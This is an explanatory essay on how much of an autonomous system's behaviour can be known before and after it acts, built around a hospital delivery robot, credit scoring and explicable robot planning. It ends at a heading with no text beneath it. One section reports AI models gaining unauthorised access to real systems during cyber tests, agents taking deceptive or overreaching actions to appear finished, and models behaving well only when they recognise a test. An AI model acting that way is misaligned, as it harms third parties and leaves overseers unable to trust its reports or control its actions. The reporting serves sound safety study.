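# Transparency of autonomous systems before and after they act: traceability, intelligibility and explicability

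## What does it mean to explain a system before it acts, and after?

An autonomous system makes its own decisions in response to its inputs, with varying degrees of human involvement. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, drones, and software such as a program that scores loan applicants. Before a system acts, people have to decide whether and how to rely on it. Ex ante transparency is information available at that stage about how the system works and what it will or may do. After the system has acted, especially if something has gone wrong, people want to find out what happened and who is accountable. Ex post transparency is information available then about what the system did and why.

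*IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), describes a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE that defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision or action, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Philosophers of technology also use the word for something close to the opposite. *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, distinguishes seeing *into* a device from seeing *through* it. A practised typist sees through the keyboard to the sentence and may not know how the keyboard works. Transparency before a system acts (ex ante) and after it acts (ex post) both involve seeing into the system.

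### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. One afternoon the robot turns off the main corridor into a side corridor, where a porter is pushing a patient on a trolley towards the scanner. They cannot pass each other, so the porter waits, then backs out, and the patient reaches the scanner late. Nobody is harmed, but the ward manager complains and the hospital opens an inquiry.

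Staff would have wanted to know some things before the robot ever left the pharmacy:

- which corridors it may use, and what makes it leave its usual route
- whether it can tell a patient's trolley from a linen cart, and which of them it gives way to
- whether the supplier ever tried it in corridors this narrow
- how to stop it, or push it aside by hand.

The investigator's list is different:

- where the robot was from moment to moment, and what its sensors registered
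- whether it detected the trolley at all, and what it took the trolley for
- which other routes it considered, and why the side corridor won
- which version of the software and of the map it was running, and whether anyone had recently changed a setting
- what the porter did, and what training the porter had received
- who approved the robot for that floor.

Staff ask about kinds of situation, while the investigator asks about the events of one afternoon. Two of the investigator's questions concern the porter's training and the approval rather than the machine.

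### Two distinctions

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) classify explanations by subject and timing as part of an argument about EU data protection law. A system-level explanation (they write "system functionality") describes how the system works in general, while a decision-level explanation describes why it took one particular decision. Combining these two subjects with two times, before and after the decision, gives four categories.

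| | Ex ante (before the decision) | Ex post (after the decision) |
|---|---|---|
| **System functionality**: general logic, purpose and expected consequences, for example from a requirements specification or a decision tree | Possible | Possible |
| **Specific decision**: reasons and individual circumstances, for example the weight of each feature in this case | Not possible, except in principle for simple models that the provider fully discloses | Possible, within legal and technical limits |

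Their example is credit scoring. Before the program processes an application, the provider can tell the applicant what types of data the program considers, what categories its decision tree contains, that its purpose is to assign a credit score, and that lenders may use the score to set her interest rate. After the program has assigned the score, the provider can still explain all of this, and can also tell her what score she got, what data about her went into it, and how much each item weighed. Even then, complex statistical methods may limit what the provider can explain.

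Wachter and colleagues regard the lower left cell as logically empty because nobody can know the rationale of a decision that has not been made, though they make an exception for simple, disclosed models. The upper right cell is still needed because software changes. By the time the investigator arrives, the hospital's robot may be running a newer version with a newer map, and an accurate general account of that version would mislead anyone trying to understand what the robot did that afternoon.

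*Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) uses a parallel pair of terms. Prospective transparency tells users upfront how the system reaches decisions in general. Retrospective transparency shows, step by step, how and why the system reached its decision in a specific case, and the paper describes it as important for audits. The terms combine both distinctions, general or particular and before or after. This is convenient, but it leaves no name for a general account given afterwards, which is the upper right cell.

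Computer scientists often call explanations of a whole system "global" and explanations of a single decision "local". The review *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) matches global explanations with explanations of models, and local ones with explanations of behaviour. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) add an intermediate type, the "cohort" explanation, which covers a group of similar cases. Most of what the ward staff wanted is of this type. They need to know what the robot tends to do when it meets a trolley in a narrow corridor, rather than how the whole route planner works or why the robot made a particular turn.

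An explanation can also come during the event it explains. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, write $t_E$ for the time of the explanation and $t_X$ for the time of the event. The explanation comes before the event if $t_E < t_X$, after it if $t_E > t_X$, and during it if the two are equal. To use this notation, one has to specify the event. Suppose a panel on the robot displays "main corridor blocked, turning left" just after the robot has decided to turn. The message is ex post with respect to that decision but ex ante with respect to the robot's meeting with the trolley a few seconds later, and it is useful to the porter only in the second respect.

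### Traceability, intelligibility, explicability, explainability

A system is traceable if people can follow its development and actions step by step through records. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) includes the purpose for which people built the system. Kuznietsov and colleagues set a much stricter test: an outside auditor must be able to follow the full causal chain from input to output. This rules out any system that relies on a black box (a model whose inner workings people cannot read, such as a large neural network). If the hospital robot recognises obstacles with a neural network and its operators keep flawless records of every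 version, setting and decision, it meets Ojewale and colleagues' definition but fails Kuznietsov and colleagues' test.

A system is intelligible to a person who can understand how it works or why it acted. A complete log of the robot's sensor readings may be intelligible to its engineers and meaningless to the porter. A supplier's animation of the robot politely giving way may be clear to everybody but not be based on any record. This understanding doesn't have to be deep. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence in Chemical Research and Development* follows an earlier review in treating intelligibility as understanding what a model does, without any account of its internal structure. By that definition, the robot is already intelligible in one respect to a porter who knows that it takes the side corridor whenever the main one is crowded.

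Explicability, in AI ethics, is intelligibility together with accountability. The definition comes from *AI4People*, a 2018 ethical framework by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, which pairs the question "how does it work?" with the question "who is responsible for the way it works?" Accountability requires more than a name on a form. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, adopt a definition from political science on which an actor owes a forum an explanation and a justification, the forum may ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In the hospital, then, explicability requires that the porter can understand the turn and also that some person or organisation has to answer for it. (Robot planners use "explicable" in another sense, for a plan that matches what a human observer expects, and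 accountability is no part of that.)

Explainability is the capacity of a system, or of tools that people apply to it, to produce explanations. Sources disagree about what counts as an explanation. The P7001 draft defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts have access to a system's internal state and decision-making. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system explainable if its output comes with an explanation, though they grant that the explanation may not reflect what caused the decision. Leue and colleagues settle on a far stricter definition, in which an explanation consists of provably correct information that measurably helps its audience understand.

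Suppose the robot turns because its map is out of date, but its panel reads "obstacle ahead". Kuznietsov and colleagues could still call the robot explainable, but Leue and colleagues would deny that the message is an explanation. The message lacks what is usually called faithfulness. A faithful explanation states what actually caused the output, rather than just giving a plausible story.

Many authors make none of these distinctions. The scoping review *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* found transparency, explainability, interpretability or explicability in 29 of 33 papers, whose authors did not clearly distinguish the terms. Official texts also group the concepts in their own way. The EU's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI, as the PANELFIT guidance restates them, make traceability one of three parts of transparency, alongside explainability and communication.

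### "Post hoc" does not mean "ex post"

"Ex post" and "post hoc" both suggest "afterwards" and are often confused. Ex post refers to the time after the system has acted. In machine learning, post hoc usually refers to a technique for explaining a model that has already been trained, often using a second, simpler model that approximates it. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts such methods with "ante-hoc" ones, where the model itself is interpretable by design.

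Whether an explanation method is post hoc doesn't determine whether the explanation comes before or after the system acts. If engineers fit a small decision tree to the behaviour of the robot's route planner and show it to staff a month before the first delivery, the method is post hoc but the transparency is ex ante. If the planner instead consists of readable rules and, after the turn, the robot displays the rule it applied, the explanation is ex post even though nobody used a post hoc method.

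Part of the confusion comes from describing post hoc methods as running after the model has made a decision, as both *Human-aligned Deep Learning* and Kuznietsov and colleagues do. This is right in a narrow sense, because an imitator needs decisions to imitate, but those decisions can come from a simulator, long before the robot meets a patient.

Other authors use "post-hoc" only for timing. *XABPs* (2025), a paper on automated business processes, sorts explanations into ex-ante, run-time and "post-hoc" (after execution). Leue and colleagues use "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" for before and after the event, and Felzmann and colleagues (2019) define retrospective transparency through "post hoc explanations". The term can also concern an explanation's faithfulness. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) contrasts "post-hoc rationalisation" with introspective explanation, which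 draws on the system's actual decision process. A rationalisation may fit the observed behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault, so it could mislead an investigator who takes it at face value.

### Who needs which kind, and when

The ward staff are the users, and they mainly need ex ante information, in enough detail to predict what the robot will do in the situations they meet. Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that could answer "what would you do if I fell down?" as well as "why did you do that?" The second question is ex post, but users often ask it because the answer helps them predict what the robot will do next time, as when a nurse learns why it turned left.

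A safety certifier also works before deployment but needs far more detail. Winfield and colleagues require, at minimum, documentation of how the maker checked that the system meets its specification and is the right system for the job. Higher levels of transparency may require source code and, for a system that learns, details of its training data. The standard of evidence depends on the danger, so it is much higher for a driverless car than for a music recommender.

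The person affected may never have chosen to use the system. The loan applicant at least knows that a decision about her is coming, whereas the patient on the trolley just happened to be in the robot's path. Beforehand, the patient can expect at most to be told that a robot shares the corridors and what it records about the people it passes. Afterwards, the patient may want a short explanation of the particular decision and somebody to complain to.

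After a system acts, investigators need information about its individual decisions and a general account of the system as it was at the time. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where an AI assistant drafts visit notes and a safety office later notices delays in following up abnormal test results. The reviewers have to establish which version was active, how its settings changed, how often clinicians accepted its drafts with minimal edits, and who approved its wider use. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments these details are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and email threads.

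How much an investigator can learn depends on choices designers make early. Winfield and colleagues sketch a specification for a fictional hospital cleaning robot whose data log records high-level decisions but not the reasons for them, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. That may be sensible for a vacuum cleaner. If the delivery robot kept the same kind of log, the inquiry could establish that it chose the side corridor but would have to infer why.

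Courts become involved last. Winfield and colleagues expect lawyers and expert witnesses to use the material of users, certifiers and investigators, and also to examine the maker's quality management and ethical risk assessment. A court may also have to judge whether people were right to put the robot into service, which a record of events does not settle. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software releases, separating how things relate (traceability) from whether the evidence available at the time warranted the release (justifiability). The ex ante documents matter again when a court judges the decision to use the robot. For example, the manual the supplier wrote to help nurses work with the robot becomes evidence of what the hospital had been told.

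## How much can be known about a system's behaviour before it acts?

Wachter and colleagues argue that a specific decision cannot logically be explained before it is made, unless the model is simple and fully disclosed. They give this exception only one sentence, but it weakens their claim more than they suggest.

### A score the applicant can work out at home

Suppose a lender publishes this rule, with income in thousands, and accepts anyone who scores at least 350:

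score = 300 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments

An applicant earns 40,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 300 + 80 − 40 = 340, so the lender will refuse her. The missed payment lowered her score by 40 points, and without it she would have 380. Even with the missed payment, she would pass if she earned 45,000. In general, an applicant with *m* missed payments needs an income of at least 25 + 20*m* thousand, so each missed payment takes another 20,000 of income to offset. She can work out all of this about her own case before she applies, and she may decide to wait for a pay rise.

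So the barrier cannot be a logical one, because a logical barrier would hold for even the simplest model. The applicant can predict the decision because she knows the rule and her own figures, and can count on the lender to apply the same rule next week with no element of chance. If any of these conditions fails, the forecast may be wrong. Another applicant, with an income of 50,000 and one missed payment, expects 360 and a loan. If the lender's file wrongly lists two missed payments, he gets 320 and a refusal, for a reason he could not have foreseen. Beforehand, he knew only what the result and the reason would be if the lender applied this rule to these figures. He can find out which figures the lender used only afterwards, so that part of the original claim still holds.

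People can predict a system's output if they can run it themselves, even when the system is complex. Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a large neural network and lets applicants run it on their own figures. They still get the exact result in advance, and by changing the income and running the network again they can find the point where refusal turns into approval. But they lose a readable account of how the figures lead to the score, which the simpler formula gave them. A lender has reasons to offer neither access nor a simple model, because competitors could copy the model and applicants could tailor their figures to it.

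Even with full disclosure, the hospital's delivery robot is harder to predict than the decision about the applicant, who already knows her income. What the robot does at three in the afternoon depends partly on who is standing in the side corridor, which nobody knows at nine that morning.

### Plans, hypothetical questions, simulations, proofs and limits

One remedy is to wait until the inputs are nearly known. If the robot's panel displays "turning left in ten metres" and the robot travels at one metre per second, the porter gets ten seconds' notice of a particular action. The robot has already decided by then, but the porter can still use the time before it turns.

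The announcement establishes what the robot will do if nothing relevant changes. A cleaner stepping out of a doorway can make it obsolete. So can the announcement itself: the porter reads it and hurries to clear the side corridor, the sensors pick up something moving fast there, and the robot plans again. (Whether people would have expected the plan without any announcement is a separate matter, which robot planners discuss under the name of explicable plans.)

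A care robot that can answer "what would you do if I fell down?" gives much longer notice of its behaviour. The answer's reliability depends on how the robot produces it. If the software feeds the imagined fall into the same planner that steers the robot, the answer comes from a simulation and is about as good as the description of the fall. If a separate language module composes the answer from the manual, it may be fluent but unrelated to what the planner would choose. In both cases somebody has to think of the question. Staff will ask about trolleys and wheelchairs, but probably not about a foil balloon drifting at sensor height. A robot that keeps learning may also behave differently a few months after giving a correct answer.

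Simulation can test far more situations than staff could ask about. Suppose the supplier simulates 3,000 deliveries and the robot hits nothing. If the chance of a collision on each delivery were *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The supplier can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the robot collides on fewer than one delivery in a thousand. At 100 deliveries a day, that bound still allows about 36 collisions a year. Lowering it to one a year would take about 110,000 clean runs, which would need little computing power.

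The bound applies only to the simulated hospital, where porters behave as a programmer expects. Real porters discover within a week that the robot always stops, and start cutting in front of it. Observing them before the robot arrived would not have revealed this habit, because its arrival caused it.

A formal proof covers every case that its mathematical model allows, not just a sample. Suppose the robot moves at *v* = 1.5 metres per second, needs *t* = 0.2 seconds to react, and brakes at *a* = 1.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres. If it always starts to brake when an obstacle is 1.2 metres ahead, it cannot hit a stationary one. This holds whatever the route planner outputs and however opaque it is. The method is attractive because it lets engineers put a small, checkable brake controller around a neural network that nobody can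 check. The network can keep learning as long as the controller stays fixed.

The proof does not show whether the robot will turn left, though, and it holds only if its premises are true. If a wet floor halves the braking, the stopping distance grows to 1.8 metres. If a porter pushes a trolley towards the robot at one metre per second, the trolley covers 1.2 metres while the robot is stopping, so the safe gap on a dry floor becomes 2.25 metres. The calculation also leaves out any obstacle that the sensors miss.

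This makes it appealing to limit where the robot goes. Its operating domain is the set of conditions under which its makers have shown that it works as intended, such as wide, dry corridors at night. Keeping the robot within this domain reduces the number of situations that anyone has to predict and helps keep the assumptions of the proof and the simulation true, though it doesn't make any particular action predictable. Someone also has to enforce the limit and notice when it fails.

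Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a failure. An outside partner had built tests of the hacking ability of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Claude was told in the tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found three of them in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January 2026, only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

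In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope the testers intended in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Advance testing can miss behaviour that occurs this often. If the runs were independent, a tester who stopped after five would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

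### Predicting without understanding, and the reverse

The neural-network lender showed that a person can predict a system without understanding it. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats the two as separate demands on military AI. A system should do what people expect of it, and it should do so for intelligible reasons. The study then asks what level of each is appropriate in a given instance of use, which implies that both come in degrees and that a commander might need more of one than of the other. (Limits on where and when a weapon may operate are one way of needing less of both.)

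Outside computing, people often predict what something will do without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Similarly, if the hospital robot has given way to trolleys on 10,000 deliveries, the porters can reasonably expect it to do so tomorrow, even though none of them could explain how it recognises a trolley.

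People can also understand a system completely without being able to predict what it will do. Suppose engineers program a robot to choose at random between equally long routes so that it doesn't clog one corridor. Everyone can understand this rule, but nobody can say which way the robot will go. Behaviour can be hard to predict even without randomness. Two robots that each follow a simple rule may meet in a doorway with three people in it and make a sequence of moves that nobody foresaw, so a porter who fully understands each robot still can't tell how long he will have to wait.

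People need intelligibility as well as predictability before a system acts, because a track record covers only conditions like those in which the system has operated. Suppose the hospital buys new trolleys with mirrored side panels. The porters can learn very little from the 10,000 deliveries about how the robot will behave around them. An engineer who knows that the robot finds obstacles with a laser scanner, and that mirrors deflect laser light, can foresee the danger before the first trolley leaves the storeroom. Understanding how a system works is valuable in advance mainly because it helps people judge which changes matter, and so how far they can rely on the record.

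### What developers can promise about a frontier model

Frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, are an extreme case. Users can type anything, so nobody can list all the possible inputs. The models also act through other software for hours at a time, and a developer may release several in a year. The main public document developers issue beforehand is the system card, a report on their pre-release tests.

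Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, appeared on September 1. Many of its main findings concern what the model can do. The model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It is also still well below the company's own researchers at AI research. On alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend, Anthropic revised its forecast after an inquiry into past events. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about the model's behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

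Like the braking proof, a statement that a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is useful because nobody has to predict whether the model would try. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, relied on this reasoning when it reviewed Anthropic's case that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was low, as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could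 have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

An argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited must be made again for each new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic has since released a series of much stronger models. The argument also requires an upper bound on what the model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish such a bound, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR still thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends and a little information from Anthropic.

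To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what the company supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Three weeks after the release of 5.1, METR (2026) found the next model, Mythos 5.2, substantially better at tasks whose results are easy to verify. It thought full automation of AI research unlikely, but acknowledged uncertainty. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

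The margin of safety may already be thin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Once a model could do serious damage, its developer has to show that it would not, which is much harder to establish in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Much of this evidence is a track record, some of it from other models. The report concedes that the record could mislead in several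 ways. For example, capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and a model might misbehave only in contexts that the testers did not find.

Another limitation it names is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This makes track records in particular less reliable, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test, as a driver may slow down only for speed cameras. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's alignment tests. The problem does not arise for the hospital's robot, which cannot tell a trial corridor from a real one.

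METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some idea of what can replace these tests. It describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined real incidents, the incentives that training creates, and the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and put little weight on benchmarks of what models are inclined to do. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. These findings are useful for statistical prediction. A manager who gives an agent a task near the edge of its ability should expect shortcuts and check for them, even though nobody can predict which run will contain one.

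METR also considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. A company's own staff may use a model well before the public does, so an assessment at release can come after the model has begun to act. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also have to take many of the grounds for its conclusions on trust. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

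### Forecasts from inside the model

Interpretability research studies how trained models work internally. If it could show what a model will do in new conditions, it would provide evidence that does not depend on the model behaving in a test as it would in use.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained many models to classify strings of brackets, using data that fit two different rules. A model could learn to accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or it could learn to check that the brackets nest properly. The string `())(` passes the first check and fails the second. Both rules give perfect results on strings like those in the training data, so a model's record on such strings can't show which rule it learned. The researchers found that they could predict which rule a model would apply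 where the two disagree from a simple analysis of its attention patterns, which show what parts of the input the model draws on at each step.

The patterns predicted the model's behaviour even where the model did not use them in any straightforward way to reach its answer, much as a barometer predicts a storm without causing it. In one setting, the researchers disabled parts of the models, and the behaviour on new strings stayed the same. Looking inside a model can therefore improve prediction without yielding a faithful explanation. The researchers also had an important advantage, because they knew the two candidate rules beforehand. Nobody has such a list for a frontier model. According to the paper, interpretability researchers rarely try to predict outputs on unseen data.

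Research on larger models has mostly examined what they represent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reissues Anthropic research from 2024 on the long-superseded Claude 3 Sonnet, extracted "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Its authors hoped that interpretability might become a "test set for safety", able to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. This requires the analysis to work on unfamiliar inputs, and they saw two encouraging signs that it could. Features found using only text also responded to images, and a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to abstract discussion and to flawed code. They rightly warned against inferring much from this, since a feature that recognises a security flaw doesn't show whether the model will report the flaw or exploit it.

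Another approach is to build models that people can read from the start, which would widen the exception that Wachter and colleagues made for simple models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models with an added module that represents human-understandable concepts, trained with amounts of computing power that varied a thousandfold. The module changed the rate at which performance improves with computing power by only a small, fixed amount, and the measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. This result counts against the view that a readable model must be tiny, but it doesn't fully answer the old objection that readable models have to be weak. If the change in rate is for the worse, even a small one will add up over many further orders of magnitude of computing power, and the largest model in the study has 8 billion parameters, which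 is modest by current standards.

The researchers also used the smaller models to predict the largest model's validation loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Their forecast was within 0.11 nats, which corresponds to an error of roughly 12% in the probability that the model typically gives to the next piece of text. Such a forecast is valuable to an engineer planning an expensive training run. But the loss is an average over a great deal of text, and the UK testers could not have used a similar figure for Mythos 5 to predict which nine of their 43 runs would go out of bounds.

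## Can a system be designed to act as people expect?

Simulations, proofs and interpretability research are meant to help people predict a system's behaviour without changing it. A designer can also make the system behave as people already expect. In robot planning, a plan that matches those expectations is called explicable.

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot cannot move around easily, breaking the bulbs may well be the plan that takes the least effort, and it would darken the room. The person who gave the order had the blinds or the switch in mind and probably never thought to forbid breaking the bulbs.

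### The robot's model and the observer's model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines the model a robot plans with as the current situation, the goal and the available actions. For each action, the model lists what must be true beforehand, what the action changes and its cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the robot looks for the one with the lowest total cost. The observer's model has the same parts, but it contains what the person believes about the robot's situation, goal and actions.

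*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block and then fold itself up for no apparent reason. The plan is the best one in the robot's model but not in the observer's. Such surprise need not mean that the robot has made a mistake. The book compares it to our surprise when a toddler makes an optimal chess move.

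Explicable planning weighs the robot's costs against the observer's expectations. Zhang and colleagues look for the plan that minimises the robot's cost plus α times the plan's distance from the one the observer expects, where α is a weight. Because the observer's model is hidden, their software learns to estimate this distance from examples in which people have labelled each of the robot's actions with the task it seems to serve. An action that fits no task counts as inexplicable. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, measure the distance by cost instead, so that a plan is explicable if it is about as cheap as any plan could be in the observer's model. Putting this measure into the first formula, the robot chooses the plan that minimises

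C_R(plan) + α × [C_H(plan) − lowest C_H]

Here C_R is the plan's cost in the robot's model and C_H is its cost in the observer's model. The bracketed term is zero if the observer knows of no better plan, and it grows as the plan looks more wasteful to her.

### Which corridor should the robot take?

Suppose the hospital's staff believe that the delivery robot takes 60 seconds by the main corridor and 90 by the side corridor. The robot's map shows a blockage in the main corridor that would increase the trip to 200 seconds.

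| Route | Cost in the robot's model | Cost in the staff's model | Apparent waste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 200 | 60 | 0 | 200 |
| Side corridor | 90 | 90 | 30 | 90 + 30α |

The totals are equal when α = 110/30, or about 3.7. At lower values the robot takes the side corridor and surprises people, and at higher values it takes the main corridor, as they expect. The weight α sets how many seconds of its own time the robot will give up to avoid one second of apparent waste.

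With a high α, the robot spends 110 extra seconds conforming to a false belief, which is rather perverse. It still surprises people, because a nurse who expects the medicine after 60 seconds has to wait 200. The formula compares plans, but the staff have expectations about more than the route.

It would be better for the robot to announce "main corridor blocked". If the staff then revise their estimate for the main corridor to 200 seconds, the quickest route in their model is the side corridor, at 90 seconds. The side corridor now has a total of 90 and the main corridor 200 + 110α, so the robot takes the side corridor, as the staff expect, whatever the value of α.

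### Correcting the observer's model

Planning researchers call this model reconciliation. In the Fetch paper, an explanation is a set of changes to the observer's model. Each change must agree with the robot's model, and together they must bring the robot's plan closer to being the best one according to the observer's model. The explanation is complete if the plan becomes the best one. For Fetch, the single correction that the robot can move only with its arm tucked is enough.

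The robot could instead list every difference between the two models, but most of them usually don't matter to the plan. In the paper's tests on block-stacking problems with ten differences, the shortest complete explanation contained two or three corrections. Finding it can be slow because the software must make a new plan for each set of corrections it tries. In one problem with ten differences, the search took almost two hours.

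A short explanation can also stop working when the observer learns more about the robot. Suppose Fetch's observer has accepted that the arm must be tucked, and later learns that the robot must also crouch before it moves. She doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan now seems to be missing a step. The paper defines a longer kind of explanation that stays valid however her understanding is later corrected, but finding one takes more computation in most of the test problems.

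*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* lets the robot choose its plan and its explanation together. The robot minimises the number of corrections plus α times the extra cost of the plan in its own model, provided the plan is the best one in the observer's corrected model. A high α makes the robot explain more and conform less, which is the opposite of its effect in the corridor formula. In the hospital, silently taking the main corridor scores 110α, and taking the side corridor with one correction scores 1, so the robot should explain once α exceeds 1/110, or about 0.009. One short message is well worth sending here, though it would be less so for a robot with a poor radio link in a collapsed building.

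The paper demonstrates the method with such a robot, whose human commander has an out-of-date map. Rubble blocks the route she expects. The robot can clear another blocked passage and explain one change to the map, or take a quicker route through a collapsed wall and explain three changes. Even the plan closest to her expectations requires one correction, so a robot cannot always conform without explaining.

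More recent work addresses when a robot should explain its actions. The robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) keeps a list of the actions that people would expect to follow each action. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and adds it to the list, so that it doesn't repeat the explanation later. This would work well in a home with one resident, but in a hospital, staff who weren't there for the first explanation may never get one.

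### What people made of explicable plans

Zhang and colleagues tested their method with a robot that builds towers from blocks. Heavy blocks took the robot more effort to lift but looked the same as light ones, so the plan that took the least effort could seem roundabout. In each of eight problems, 13 people watched videos of two plans, the least-effort plan and one the software had chosen to be explicable. They marked which actions they could understand as part of building the tower, and scored each plan out of ten. They understood 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the least-effort plans, and the average scores were 9.65 and 6.92 respectively.

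The difference is large, but the researchers had picked problems where the ordinary plan was likely to look odd, and the participants only watched. *Explicability?*, a 2018 survey by Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues that shares several authors with the study, raises two further doubts. People can say what an action is for without having expected it. Participants may also have reported what they would like the robot to do rather than what they expected. For example, porters might expect a robot to cut through the waiting area but wish it wouldn't.

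In the study reported in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, 27 people played the commander in a mock rescue. They looked at routes on a map that might be out of date and judged whether each was the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People asked for explanations much less often when the route was explicable, meaning it was the best one on their own map. Even then, they asked for one about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. People are not perfect planners, so they may not realise that a plan is the best one in their own model.

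Conforming to people's expectations made the robot's routes much less efficient. Its own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, whereas the explicable routes needed none but had a cost of 16. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, but participants questioned them roughly as often as the robot's best routes, since both looked wrong on their maps. This suggests that partly meeting people's expectations may reduce how much the robot has to explain without making its behaviour look any more sensible.

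Explanations of this kind seem to suit people. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier studies, also using maps, in which participants understood explanations by model reconciliation and thought them necessary.

### Showing the goal early

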